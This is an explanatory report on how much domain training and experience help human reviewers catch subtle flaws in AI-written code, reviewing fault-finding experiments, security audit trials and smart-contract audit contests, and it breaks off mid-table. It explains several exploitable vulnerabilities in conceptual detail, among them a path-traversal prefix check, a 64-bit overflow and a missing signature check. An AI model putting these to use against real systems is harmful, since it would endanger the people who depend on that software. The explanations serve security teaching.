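# How much domain training a reviewer needs to catch subtle flaws in AI-written code

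## What a reviewer of AI-written code has to catch, and how success is measured

In code review, someone, usually a colleague of the author, reads a change to a program before the team adopts it, to find faults and judge its quality. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe it as the lightweight successor to code inspection, an older and more laborious procedure with scheduled meetings and fixed roles such as moderator. AI systems now write many of the changes that people review. How often a reviewer notices a subtle flaw in such a change depends partly on what the reviewer knows about its subject, and the strength of that effect has to be measured.

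A review begins when an author submits a change, on most platforms as a pull request, which is a set of edits with a request to merge them into the shared program. The review tool marks deleted lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and shows a few unchanged lines around them for context. The author, or a piece of software, picks one or more reviewers, who read the edits, comment on particular lines, and then approve the change, reject it or wait for a new version. The author answers and revises, and the cycle can repeat several times. Automatic tests usually run alongside the review, calling the new code with known inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Teams also use review to spread knowledge of the code and share responsibility for it, so reviewers rarely read only for faults. Earlier research summarised in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*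 (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that review is mentally demanding and limited by attention, and that the size and layout of a change affect how many defects reviewers find.

At some of the largest software producers, AI now writes most new code. Google's share reached 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of its new code in May 2026. Nobody knows the share for the whole industry. Professionals surveyed by the firm Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their 2025 code, but that figure covers a different population and uses a looser definition, so it can't be meaningfully averaged with Google's. Human review has not kept up. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review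 at Meta* (2026) reports that over a year, the lines in each human-submitted change roughly doubled, changes per developer rose by 51%, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. At another company, which had ordered its engineers to double their output, the share of changes with at least one human review dropped from 89% to 68%, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026 and found that 56% had more trouble keeping up with reviews than before, while 22% had less. In a survey by the publisher LeadDev, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, as Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders…*.

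### A flaw that passes its tests

A subtle flaw is a fault in code that compiles, looks reasonable and passes the available tests. In an invented example, a website lets staff download reports by name, and a programmer asks an AI model to stop users from fetching any other file on the server. The model proposes this change in Python.

```diff
  BASE = "/srv/reports"

  def read_report(name):
-     path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
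+     path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
+     if not path.startswith(BASE):
+         raise PermissionError(name)
      return open(path).read()
```

The top line stores the address of the folder that holds the reports. The next line starts a function, `read_report`, which receives a file name that the user has typed. The deleted line joined the folder and the name, so that `may.txt` became `/srv/reports/may.txt`. This was unsafe because two dots in a file address mean "go up one folder", so a user who typed `../../etc/passwd` would get outside the reports folder and receive the server's list of accounts.

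The replacement line joins the two parts as before, then uses `realpath` to work out where the address leads once the dots are applied. The next line checks whether the resulting address starts with `/srv/reports`. If it does not, the `raise` line stops the function with an error. Otherwise, the last line opens the file and returns its contents.

Two tests accompany the change. One requests `may.txt` and gets the report, and the other requests `../../etc/passwd` and gets the error. Both pass, but the code is still wrong because `startswith` compares characters, not folders. If the server also has a folder called `/srv/reports-private`, a user can type `../reports-private/salaries.txt`. The resulting address begins with `/srv/reports`, so the function returns the file. To fix this, the check should look for `/srv/reports/`, with the closing slash.

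This flaw is a vulnerability, meaning that someone could use it to make the program violate its security rules. Many subtle flaws are not vulnerabilities. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but introduced a new fault in how users view their mail, which the team noticed only after adopting the change. A more general complaint in the interviews was that such changes can pass every test and fix the local issue while causing damage elsewhere that takes domain knowledge to see. In the survey, 27% of developers met subtly incorrect code at least half the time. Compared with before AI-assisted authoring, 40% met it more often and 26% less often, so more developers reported a rise than a fall, but most did not report a rise.

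The example also has the features that practitioners find hard to identify. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a questionnaire in which 34 practitioners and researchers rated most bugs in model output as easy to identify, especially with an editor that checks code as they type. The difficult ones were misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions, and omitted edge cases. Here the unconfirmed assumption is that a matching prefix means a matching folder, and the omitted edge case is a neighbouring folder with a longer name.

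### Four things that pass for experience

The Python in those lines is simple, and a beginner can learn what `startswith` does in a minute. A reviewer is more likely to spot the flaw if they have already come across this class of attack, known as path traversal, and learned that simply comparing prefixes is a common but faulty defence against it. That knowledge comes from domain training, which means instruction or practice in the subject the flaw belongs to (web security here, cryptography or accounting elsewhere) rather than in general programming.

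Researchers who compare reviewers often record a simpler measure, which they call experience. The word can mean years of programming, how often a person reviews code, knowledge of the domain, or hours of formal training in it. A person can have a lot of one and little of another. A programmer with twenty years in computer graphics may never have written code that handles file names from untrusted users, while a student who has spent an afternoon breaking into a practice website might see the missing slash immediately.

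Experience and security training can also diverge in real samples. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners for *Software Security during Modern Code Review*. Of these, 84% had at least three years of professional development experience and 62% reviewed code at least several times a week. Yet two-thirds said their companies provided no security training and left them to learn the skills on their own, and the obstacle to secure review that respondents named most often was a lack of training and knowledge. Comparing these respondents by years of work would reveal little about the effect of training, since most had received none from their employer. In other groups, the measures rise together. Senior staff in a security team have more years, reviews, courses and knowledge than juniors, so a performance gap between the two groups cannot be attributed to any one of these.

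Reviewers also need local knowledge that no course supplies, such as whether a folder called `/srv/reports-private` exists on a particular server. The developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed traced many faults in AI-written changes to missing knowledge of this kind, especially in old or very large codebases. An outside specialist may understand the attack without knowing whether it would work on that server, while a long-serving employee may know every folder but never have heard of the attack.

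### The three steps of a catch

To catch a flaw, a reviewer has to look for that kind of flaw, recognise it in the code, and report it. The reviewer can fail at any of these steps, and each failure has a different remedy.

An attention failure happens when a reviewer could have recognised the flaw but was not looking for it. Someone who knows path traversal well may read the change above for its naming style, see that the tests pass, and approve. A knowledge failure happens when a reviewer would not recognise the flaw even when looking for it. If asked to check whether a user can escape the folder, this reviewer will trace `../../etc/passwd` through the code, see that it leads to the error, and approve the change, believing it is safe. Reviewers may fail to report a flaw for other reasons, such as doubting their own judgement or not wanting to hold up a colleague. One developer told Newman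 and colleagues that authors in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review", and 41% of those surveyed felt pressure to review faster at least half the time.

The chance that a reviewer catches a flaw is the product of three probabilities: that the reviewer looks, that a reviewer who looks recognises the flaw, and that one who recognises it reports it. With invented values of 50%, 60% and 90%, the chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27%. If a single sentence of instruction made every reviewer look, the chance would double to 54%. A course that raised recognition from 60% to 90% without changing how many reviewers look would bring it only to about 41%. Once every reviewer looks, however, only training can raise the chance much above 54%, because 90% of those who recognise the flaw already report it. Training also helps more than instruction if everyone already looks but only one in ten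 recognises the flaw, since an instruction to look would then have no effect.

This suggests that the two failures can be distinguished by telling reviewers what kind of fault to look for and seeing who still misses it. Reviewers who now find the flaw had missed it through lack of attention, and those who still miss it mostly lack the knowledge. The separation is imperfect because nobody can look for a class of fault they have never heard of, so training probably helps reviewers look for faults as well as recognise them. An instruction that names the fault precisely enough ("check that the prefix ends in a slash") is also a small amount of training in itself.

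What developers say about themselves suggests that failures of attention and of knowledge are both common. When Braz and Bacchelli asked respondents which issues they focus on in review, without mentioning security, 9 of the 182 named it. Once the questions turned to security, 111 said they always consider it. That second number may be inflated, because respondents would like to appear conscientious. Braz and Bacchelli take the mismatch as a sign that security may not be a priority and that people may assess it less often than they report. This suggests a lack of attention, but 44 respondents also complained about missing training, which suggests a lack of knowledge. A questionnaire cannot show how many real misses come from each, because people do not know about the flaws they missed.

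### Detection rates, false alarms and odds

The detection rate can be the share of reviewers who report a given flaw, which mostly reflects how hard that flaw is to catch. If 100 people read the change above and 40 object to the prefix check, the rate is 40%. It can also be the share of flaws that a given reviewer reports, so someone who finds 4 of 10 also scores 40%. This second rate reflects how good the reviewer is across a set of flaws, and it depends on who chose the set. Equal percentages from two studies may therefore measure quite different things.

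The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that a reviewer reports as flawed. A detection rate is hard to interpret without it, because a reviewer who rejects every change detects 100% of flaws.

Researchers comparing groups often report an odds ratio instead of two percentages. The odds of detection are the chance of catching a flaw divided by the chance of missing it, so a 60% detection rate means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. Researchers like it because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces it directly and can adjust it for other differences between the groups. Readers tend to mistake it for a ratio of detection rates, which is a serious error when detection is common. In each row of this table, the trained group detects exactly twice as many flaws as the untrained group.

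| Untrained group | Trained group | Ratio of the rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 45% | 90% | 2.0 | 11.0 |

The practical meaning of an odds ratio also depends on the baseline detection rate. With an odds ratio of 3.5, a rate of 10% rises to 28%, which still leaves most flaws undetected, while a rate of 70% rises to 89%.

### Why rarity matters

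Researchers usually choose how many of the changes in a study contain a flaw, but flawed changes may be rare in a working team's code. If 20 of 1,000 changes are flawed, reviewers with a detection rate of 46% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would catch about 9 of the flawed changes and miss 11. They would also flag 98 of the 980 sound changes, so about one in twelve of their roughly 107 reports would be correct.

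If the same reviewers read 1,000 changes, half of them flawed, they catch 230 flawed changes and raise 50 false alarms, so more than four in five of their reports are correct. Their skill is the same in both cases. A team that sees only the higher figure will expect far more of its reviewers' objections to be correct than actually are in everyday work, and code authors who keep receiving groundless objections may stop taking them seriously.

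In the earlier example, where 20 changes in 1,000 are flawed, either doubling the detection rate to 92% or halving the false-alarm rate to 5% raises the share of correct reports to about 16%. With the higher detection rate, fewer than 2 flawed changes get through. With the lower false-alarm rate, 11 still do, but the team has 49 fewer false alarms to work through. A course or a warning can also change both rates at once, most simply by making reviewers more suspicious of everything they read. Researchers who count only catches therefore cannot tell whether a reviewer has learned to recognise a flaw or has merely started to object more often.

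## Comparisons of novice and experienced code readers

Researchers can measure the effect of experience by giving the same faulty programs to people with different amounts of it and counting the faults each person finds. Participants know they are looking for faults, so they should miss fewer through inattention than in ordinary review. Differences between the groups then come mostly from knowledge, skill and patience.

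### Seventy-four programmers and 34 faults

Basili and Selby, in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal version 1987), compared 42 students at the University of Maryland with 32 professionals who wrote satellite ground software at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a database of publications, each between 145 and 365 lines long. They contained 34 faults, some made by the original programmers and others added by the researchers. The faults were ordinary. For example, one list routine returned zero when the list held a single element.

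Each participant worked on three programs and used a different technique on each. In code reading, they worked out on paper what each small piece of the program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they saw only the specification, used it to choose inputs, and ran the program. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once, and received the specification only afterwards to compare with the output.

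Basili and Selby sorted the professionals into three levels by years of work, degree and their manager's opinion. The professionals tested three programs containing 28 faults in total, and the last column gives the share that each level found.

| Level | People | Average years of work (range) | Faults found per program | Standard deviation | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 13 | 6.1 (1.5–13.5) | 3.9 | 1.8 | 42% |
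| Intermediate | 11 | 10.9 (3.5–17.5) | 4.2 | 2.0 | 45% |
| Advanced | 8 | 15.0 (9.5–20.5) | 5.0 | 1.5 | 54% |

The advanced group found significantly more faults than either the junior or the intermediate group, but still missed nearly half of them. The junior and intermediate groups did not differ reliably from each other.

The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average, was larger in every group than the 1.1-fault gap between junior and advanced programmers. If the scores followed a bell curve, an advanced programmer's score in one session would be higher than a junior programmer's about two times in three. Some of this spread comes from differences in difficulty between the programs and techniques, but much of it comes from differences between people. Professionals' scores on a single program ranged from 0 to 8.

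Years of work predicted the number of faults found even less well than level did. The correlation was 0.22, so years accounted for about 5% of the variation. The levels overlapped a good deal in years, since one "junior" had worked for 13.5 years and one "intermediate" for 3.5. Level may have done better because a manager's opinion probably reflects differences in ability that a count of years misses.

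The students averaged under two years of professional work and the professionals ten, yet the students did about as well on two programs. In the text formatter, the 1982 class found 45% of the faults and the professionals 47%, although a smaller class in 1983 found only 36%. In the database, the 1983 class and the professionals both found 28%. The professionals clearly led only on the list operations, where they found 75% and the students 61%. The comparison is rough because the two groups read the programs in different languages.

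The gap between the best and worst techniques was wider than the gap between programmers with six and fifteen years of experience. The professionals found 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. They had mainly used functional testing before and believed it worked best. They already knew all three techniques in outline, and their only training for the experiment was a four-hour tutorial on them. Basili and Selby had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much of the readers' success came from the tutorial. The figures by experience level combine all three techniques, so they measure fault-finding in general more than reading.

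On average, the professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults when they had found 50%. Their estimates followed the true percentage most closely after code reading, with a correlation of 0.79, and had no relation to it after functional testing.

### Working memory, time and experience in modern review

The 1980s programs were short and complete, and participants read them from beginning to end. A modern reviewer sees only the edits, usually in a codebase too large to read in full. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested 50 people, 46 of them professionals, under these conditions in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (2019). Everyone reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The small change contained 3 defects and the large ones 9 and 10. The researchers had planted most of these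 defects.

The reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in each of the large ones. Individuals varied widely. In the change with 9 defects, reviewers found an average of 3.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so a fairly weak reviewer found one defect and a fairly strong one found five.

The researchers also tested 45 of the reviewers on working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. A reviewer with more working memory should find it easier to catch what Baum and colleagues call a delocalised defect, which shows up only when the reader combines several parts of the code. In the small change, for instance, a function expected an old position followed by a new one, but a line elsewhere supplied them in the reverse order.

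The next table shows how strongly several reviewer characteristics correlated with the number of defects found, measured by Kendall's tau. Tau compares reviewers in pairs. It is 1 if the reviewer who ranks higher on a characteristic always finds more defects, and 0 if there is no relation. The value of 0.24 for experience means that, ignoring ties, the more experienced reviewer found more defects in about 62% of pairs.

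| Characteristic of the reviewer | All defects | Delocalised defects |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the reviews | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Years of professional development | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Height of the screen | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| How often the person reviews code | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| How often the person programs | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Working memory score | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Experience with Java, the language used | 0.04 | 0.07 |

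Experience was modestly related to success, about as strongly as having a tall screen was. Baum and colleagues used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of all defects found, and it kept only review time. Each extra 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect found. This does not prove that slowing down helps, since conscientious people may both take longer and look harder. For delocalised defects, the procedure kept time, working memory, frequency of review and whether the person took part in a supervised company setting, but again dropped years of experience. Working memory was unrelated to finding the other defects. Half of those who took the memory test scored at least 45 out of 50, so the test could not separate the best from the good, and the true relation with working memory may be somewhat stronger.

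One comparison in this experiment separates knowledge from attention better than the correlations do. The researchers planted the same type of mistake, two values in the wrong order, in the small change and in one of the large ones. Of 25 people who reviewed that large change first, 19 had caught the mistake in the small change, but only 9, all of them among the 19, caught a particular instance of it in the large one. The other 10 knew what such a mistake looked like, since they had reported one shortly before, but still missed it among several hundred lines. More training in recognising swapped values would have helped them little. Fatigue also played a part. Reviewers spent 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second, and the average number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0, even though the researchers had randomised which change came first.

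### Students who did better than professionals

In a more recent comparison, students did better than professionals, contrary to what most people would expect. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared 62 third-year students with 42 professionals at three Italian offices. Both groups had to fix bugs in the same 1,400-line version of Pac-Man, without AI. The students fixed 55% of their bugs on average and the professionals 28%.

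Those percentages exaggerate the difference. The students had 40 minutes for four bugs, while the professionals had 45 minutes for six, so a professional who worked at the same pace as a student would have scored a lower percentage. The average student fixed 2.2 bugs and the average professional 1.7. The researchers also interrupted the professionals, but not the students, with three messages asking about their progress. The task also differs from review because participants were given a bug report that described the problem, and they only had to find and fix the cause.

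Even so, a large benefit from years of work should have shown up somewhere, and it did not. The students outperformed the professionals at the two offices where staff averaged 6.7 and 10.1 years of seniority. At the third office, where the average was 2.5 years and nearly half the staff had a master's degree in computing, students and professionals did not differ significantly. The students had practiced recently, in two training sessions on fixing bugs and then four experimental sessions before the one with Pac-Man. Romano and colleagues doubt that this practice matters much, because the professionals already fixed bugs for a living. But the professionals rated their own bug-fixing experience at only 3.1 to 3.6 out of 5, and fixing the occasional bug at work is different from doing a series of similar exercises. The experiment can't separate the effect of this practice from that of the calmer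 setting.

Experience did help in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, a 2025 experiment with a tool for debugging and automatic program repair. Students who had programmed for more than five years did 36% better at manual inspection than students who had programmed for two to five. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and like the Italian experiment, this one concerns debugging. It also compares people early in their careers, who may learn more from a few extra years than they would later.

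### What experts recognise

The usual psychological explanation of programming expertise is that experts have a large stock of familiar patterns. In the 1980s, Soloway and Ehrlich proposed in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* that this stock has two parts. Plans are generic pieces of code for common tasks, such as adding up a list of numbers or searching for an item. Rules of discourse are the conventions for combining plans, such as giving a variable a name that matches what it holds. An expert who recognises a plan can take in several lines at once.

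Researchers tested this idea by removing a line from a program and asking people to fill it in, without telling them what the program was for. Novices' answers varied widely, as you would expect from people without shared plans. Experienced programmers also struggled to understand programs that worked correctly but broke the conventions, which suggests that they relied on those conventions to read. In *Knowledge Restructuring and the Development of Expertise in Computer Programming*, Davies (1992) ran a similar test with novices, intermediates and experts, and argued that the later stages of learning consist largely of reorganising existing patterns and that suitable training could bring this about.

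Eye-tracking, which records where a reader's eyes rest (fixations), gives some support to this account. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that novices tend to read code from top to bottom, while experts jump between regions as they follow the program's logic and test guesses about it. One would expect experts to read this way if they recognise a plan and go straight to the part that could be wrong.

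Eye-tracking studies conflict on whether experts make fewer fixations than novices. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a comparison of 207 people by Aljehane and colleagues, in which novices made more fixations, looked for longer and had more dilated pupils, a sign of mental effort. But *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) cites a comparison in which experts made more fixations than novices, with no evidence of a difference in their length. The tasks differed, and experts may well look at more places when deciding whether to reuse code than when working out what it does. *From Tokens to Structure* cites experiments in which gaze differed but accuracy or speed did not, so a reader whose eyes move like an expert's does not necessarily find more.

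Reviewers who spend longer on a first scan of the whole program seem to find defects faster. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an experiment by Uwano and colleagues in which reviewers who spent too little time on this scan took longer to find the defect. Sharif and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that reviewers who scanned longer found the defect faster. A team could teach this habit quickly, but neither experiment shows whether it would help people who don't already do it, because neither assigned reviewers to scan or not to scan.

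### A flaw with no familiar pattern

If experts work by recognition, their advantage should depend on how a flaw looks. It should be large when the code breaks a familiar pattern, such as a loop that stops one item early, or when the expert has seen that kind of flaw before. Otherwise, the expert has to reason through the code step by step, and the advantage over a careful novice should shrink. The novice might even do better if the flawed code resembles a correct plan so closely that the expert accepts it at a glance.

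The faulty path check in the reports example shows how this could happen. Its steps come in the normal order for checking an input, so nothing looks out of place to someone who knows only general programming. A reviewer trained in web security may also know the pattern "prefix check without a closing slash" and stop at the check. Subtle flaws look reasonable by definition, so general experience should help less in finding them than in finding the planted bugs used in most of these experiments. If the pattern account is right, domain training should help most with the kinds of flaw it covers and only a little with other kinds.

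None of these experiments tests that prediction directly, because none compares experts and novices on flaws sorted by familiarity. Basili and Selby did sort faults by whether the programmer had written something wrong or left something out. Participants who read the code found about 55% of each kind, even though an omission leaves no faulty line to recognise. This may be because they wrote down what each piece of code did and compared the result with the specification, which can reveal an omission even to a reader who has never seen one like it. The method works only if the specification mentions the missing behaviour. A request to "stop users from fetching any other file" doesn't mention neighbouring folders, so the reviewer has to think of them unaided.

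### From "experts find more" to "training would help"

Experienced people may find more faults partly because those who stay in a field differ from those who leave it, not only because of what they have learned. Suppose that half of 100 beginners find 60% of faults and the other half find 30%, for an average of 45%. If 40 of the stronger half and 10 of the weaker half are still programming ten years later, they will average 54%, although nobody has improved. Basili and Selby's intermediate and advanced professionals happened to find the same shares, 45% and 54%. Basili and Selby also used managers' opinions to group the professionals, so a manager who had noticed that someone was good at finding faults could have placed that person in the advanced group for that reason. Selection can also work the other way, if the best programmers move into management and stop reviewing code.

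Weak results for experience are just as poor a guide to what training could do. People get very different amounts of practice in a year of work, and a reviewer who approves a flawed change may never hear about it. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) found that experienced developers introduced as many defects as novices over ten programming tasks. It attributes this to the lack of deliberate practice, which targets a particular skill and includes feedback, in normal work. The tasks involved writing code, so they are only indirect evidence about review, but the explanation applies to both. If ordinary work teaches fault-finding badly, a few hours of exercises with answers may help a reviewer much more than twenty years of work.

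Expertise and years of experience can differ, which may also reconcile the weak figures for years with older research on formal inspection. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Porter and colleagues concluded that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects a review found. An organisation choosing reviewers would therefore do better to ask what they know about the subject of a change than how long they have worked.

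Small samples limit all of these conclusions. A simple comparison needs about 64 people in each group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation 80% of the time. Basili and Selby had 8 advanced and 13 junior professionals. Each worked on three programs, which makes the individual scores steadier but does not make up for having so few people. In their 1983 class, the 4 intermediate students found 43% of the faults and the 9 junior students found 34%. This gap was larger than the one between junior and intermediate professionals, but it was not statistically significant. Baum and colleagues' experiment had 50 reviewers, which gives each correlation a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way. The correlation between years of experience and defects found could therefore be anywhere from about 0.05, which is negligible, to above 0.4, which would make experience as important as time.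 Those 50 were also the people who finished, out of 92 who started, so the least patient reviewers had already dropped out.

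## Trials of how much security auditors find

Security auditors look only for vulnerabilities, so they are less likely than ordinary reviewers to miss one through inattention. Their results are therefore a closer measure of what people can recognise.

### Thirty developers and seven vulnerabilities

For an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review Anchor CMS, a small web application for publishing websites, and report its security faults. Anchor CMS had seven known vulnerabilities of three types, all standard topics in web security courses. In SQL injection, text that a user types into a form runs as a database command. In cross-site scripting, an attacker puts a script on a page, and it runs in the browsers of other people who open that page. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a command the user never intended,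 such as "delete this article".

None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, which rules out very high detection rates but not decent ones. If every developer had a 60% chance of catching each vulnerability, independently of the others, only 2.8% of developers would find all seven, and there would be about a 43% chance that nobody in a group of 30 did. At 80% per vulnerability, at least one developer in such a group would almost certainly find all seven.

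More experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective. This agrees with the weak correlations between years of work and general fault-finding. But with only 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed one as small as the 0.22 that Basili and Selby found.

The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones. Some may have had a lower threshold for calling something a fault, and others may have worked longer and reported more of both. In either case, counting only the real vulnerabilities exaggerates the difference in skill. A client who picks the auditor who has found the most real vulnerabilities should expect more false alarms too.

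### Three flaws in a marketplace

A more recent experiment measured detection rates for particular flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. In *Defying the Odds*, Andreina, Giesen and colleagues (2024) gave 35 developers who write contracts for the Solana blockchain 90 minutes to review the code for a small marketplace. The code was in three files of 60 to 140 lines, each with one type of vulnerability and a few harmless problems such as poor variable names. The researchers asked for an ordinary review and did not mention security, so this was not quite an audit.

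One file let a user send the same number of tokens to several accounts. It multiplied that number by the number of recipients and checked that the sender owned more than the total. But the total was stored in 64 bits, so a product of 2⁶⁴ wrapped round to zero, and someone with a single token could send 2⁶³ tokens to each of two accounts. Another file checked that a given wallet owned the item for sale, but not that the wallet's owner had signed the transaction, so an attacker could accept a very low offer on the owner's behalf. The last file was meant to call a business partner's program to update a coupon's value, but it didn't check which program it was calling. An attacker could supply one that set the value to millions of tokens.

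Only 20% of the developers found at least one of these vulnerabilities, and none found them all. Four of the 35 noticed the missing signature check and two noticed the unchecked call. Andreina and colleagues concluded that 83% would probably have released a vulnerable contract, although participants had said they were confident about handling such problems. It is unclear how many of the vulnerabilities were missed through inattention. Reviewing three short files in an hour and a half should have been manageable, but developers who were busy commenting on variable names may never have considered who signs what.

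The same researchers then ran an automatic tool on all 6,324 contracts running on Solana and found the unchecked call in only 14. They think an important reason is Anchor, a software framework behind more than 88% of Solana contracts, which carries out signature and ownership checks for the programmer. If they are right, developers who would miss a flaw in review may still rarely ship it, because their tools prevent the mistake.

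### A semester of training and four million lines

In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of finding vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, a medical records system that hospitals and clinics use in several countries. OpenMRS has about four million lines of code, far too many for an auditor to read. Sixty-three students on a graduate course in software security and a team of five student researchers did most of the work. The students had a median of one year in industry and mostly little security experience. Only 7 of the 55 who gave usable survey answers had already taken a course in security or privacy.

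In systematic testing, the students wrote test cases from a published list of security requirements, then carried them out by hand. One test, for example, was to try creating an account with the password "Passw0rd". In exploratory testing, each student spent three hours attacking the system in whatever way seemed promising. Dynamic tools automated this kind of attack by sending many malformed inputs to the running program, while static tools scanned the source code for suspicious patterns. People had to review the alerts from both kinds of tool and discard the false ones.

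| Method | Vulnerabilities per hour (students) | Total found | More severe | Found by no other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 2.22 | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Static tools | 1.17 | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| Systematic testing | 0.69 | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Dynamic tools | 0.55 | 23 | 17 | 13 |

The hourly rates come from the students' own records, and the totals also include the researchers' work. Exploratory testing was the fastest method, but it had the advantage of coming at the end of the course, when the students already knew the system and many security concepts.

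The methods found very different vulnerabilities. The other methods found only one of the 823 vulnerabilities that the static tools found, although more than four-fifths of those 823 were minor. Of the 185 vulnerabilities that people found through exploratory testing by hand, 100 were cross-site scripting, which a tester can check for by typing a short script into a form and seeing whether it runs. This is as one would expect if people mostly find the kinds of flaw they have learned to try.

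The rate of 2.22 vulnerabilities per hour also overstates what a group achieves. Sixty-two students each spent three hours on exploratory testing, or 186 hours in all, which at that rate should have produced about 410 vulnerabilities. They submitted 484 reports, but after the researchers removed duplicates, incorrect reports and reports they could not reproduce, 185 remained, or about one per hour.

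How much the course contributed to these finds is unknown, because everyone in the comparison by Elder and colleagues took it and nobody tested OpenMRS before the course began. In the earlier research they set out to replicate, which used smaller medical systems, one person explored a system for 15 hours and found nothing, and another found a single vulnerability in 14 hours. Those systems may have had fewer flaws or better-hidden ones, so these results don't show whether the training helped.

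The static tools provide a better hint that practice matters. The researchers confirmed an estimated 18 to 32 vulnerabilities per hour from the tools' alerts, at least 15 times the students' rate. They had more security training than the students had at the outset, but they also worked through hundreds of alerts, many of them nearly identical, and anyone would speed up after the first few dozen.

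### Hundreds of auditors on the same code

Public audit contests come closest to a repeated trial of the same task. The owner of a smart contract publishes the code and offers a prize pool, then anyone can spend a week or two looking for vulnerabilities. Judges confirm the reports and pay more for severe flaws and for those that few others found. Since everyone works on the same code, the share of entrants who report a flaw is a rough detection rate.

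A contest that ended in November 2026 had 896 entrants competing for $50,000. The judges confirmed 8 high-severity flaws and 64 medium-severity ones, according to *Shuttle* (Xue, Gu and colleagues, 2026). No entrant found more than 6 of the high-severity flaws. An AI system built by Xue and colleagues found 6, along with 28 of the medium-severity flaws. Its total of 34 out of 72 (47%) was the second highest in the contest. Some of the other 895 entrants may also have used AI, so these figures do not show what unaided people can do.

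Only 13 of the 896 entrants (1.5%) reported one particular high-severity flaw. The contract pooled users' money for trading and rebalanced the pool automatically whenever the price left a certain range. It put no limit on how far repeated rebalancing within one transaction could shift the pool, so an attacker could trigger rebalancing repeatedly and drain 14% to 34% of the money in a position within ten transactions. To find the flaw, an auditor had to follow the pool's state across several steps and two parts of the code, much as with the delocalised defects in Baum and colleagues' experiment. The 1.5% probably understates the chance that a careful reader would catch the flaw, because entrants choose how much of the code to read and some may never have opened the flawed code.

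Skill varies a lot among entrants. In *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024), the auditing firm Consensys Diligence analyzed about three years of contests on one platform, Code4rena. For each contest, it identified the smallest group of entrants who together found every significant flaw that anyone found. The number of successful entrants per contest almost doubled, but this smallest group stayed the same size. Most of the additional people were therefore finding flaws that others had found too. A client still couldn't have hired only the small group, because nobody knows before a contest who will be in it.

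Choosing auditors by their record is more realistic, and it worked fairly well. Adding the highest-ranked auditors first covered the flaws with fewer people than starting from the bottom, though lower-ranked auditors still found additional flaws. When one of the top ten auditors took part in a contest, the flaws that only that person reported accounted for an average of 8.9% of the contest's total points, with nine points for a high-severity flaw and three for a medium one. That figure is probably inflated, because Consensys Diligence ranked the auditors on the same contests it used to measure them and left out every contest in which the auditor had no credited find.

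None of these comparisons shows how much of the best auditors' success comes from training, since nobody assigned training at random and the weaker auditors may have dropped out. The trials establish much more firmly that there is a limit to how much a single reviewer finds. None of the 30 people hired to look for vulnerabilities in a small application found them all, and neither did any of the 896 competing for money. The contest figures slightly overstate the share of flaws each competitor found, because the list of confirmed flaws contains only those that somebody found.

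### What several independent reviewers find

If one reviewer is not enough, the obvious remedy is to add more. Suppose that each reviewer has a probability *p* of catching a flaw, and that one reviewer's miss makes another's no more likely. Each misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* reviewers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them catches it is therefore

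1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Researchers have measured detection rates as low as 3% and as high as 46% in randomised tests of short instructions. At 46%, a group of five reviewers would catch the flaw about 95% of the time (1 − 0.54⁵). At 3%, it would take about 98 reviewers to do as well. The table also lists the rates for three of the smart contract flaws.

| Chance that one reviewer catches the flaw | Five reviewers | Ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for 95% |
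|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 95% | 99.8% | 5 |
| 11% (missing signature check) | 45% | 70% | 25 |
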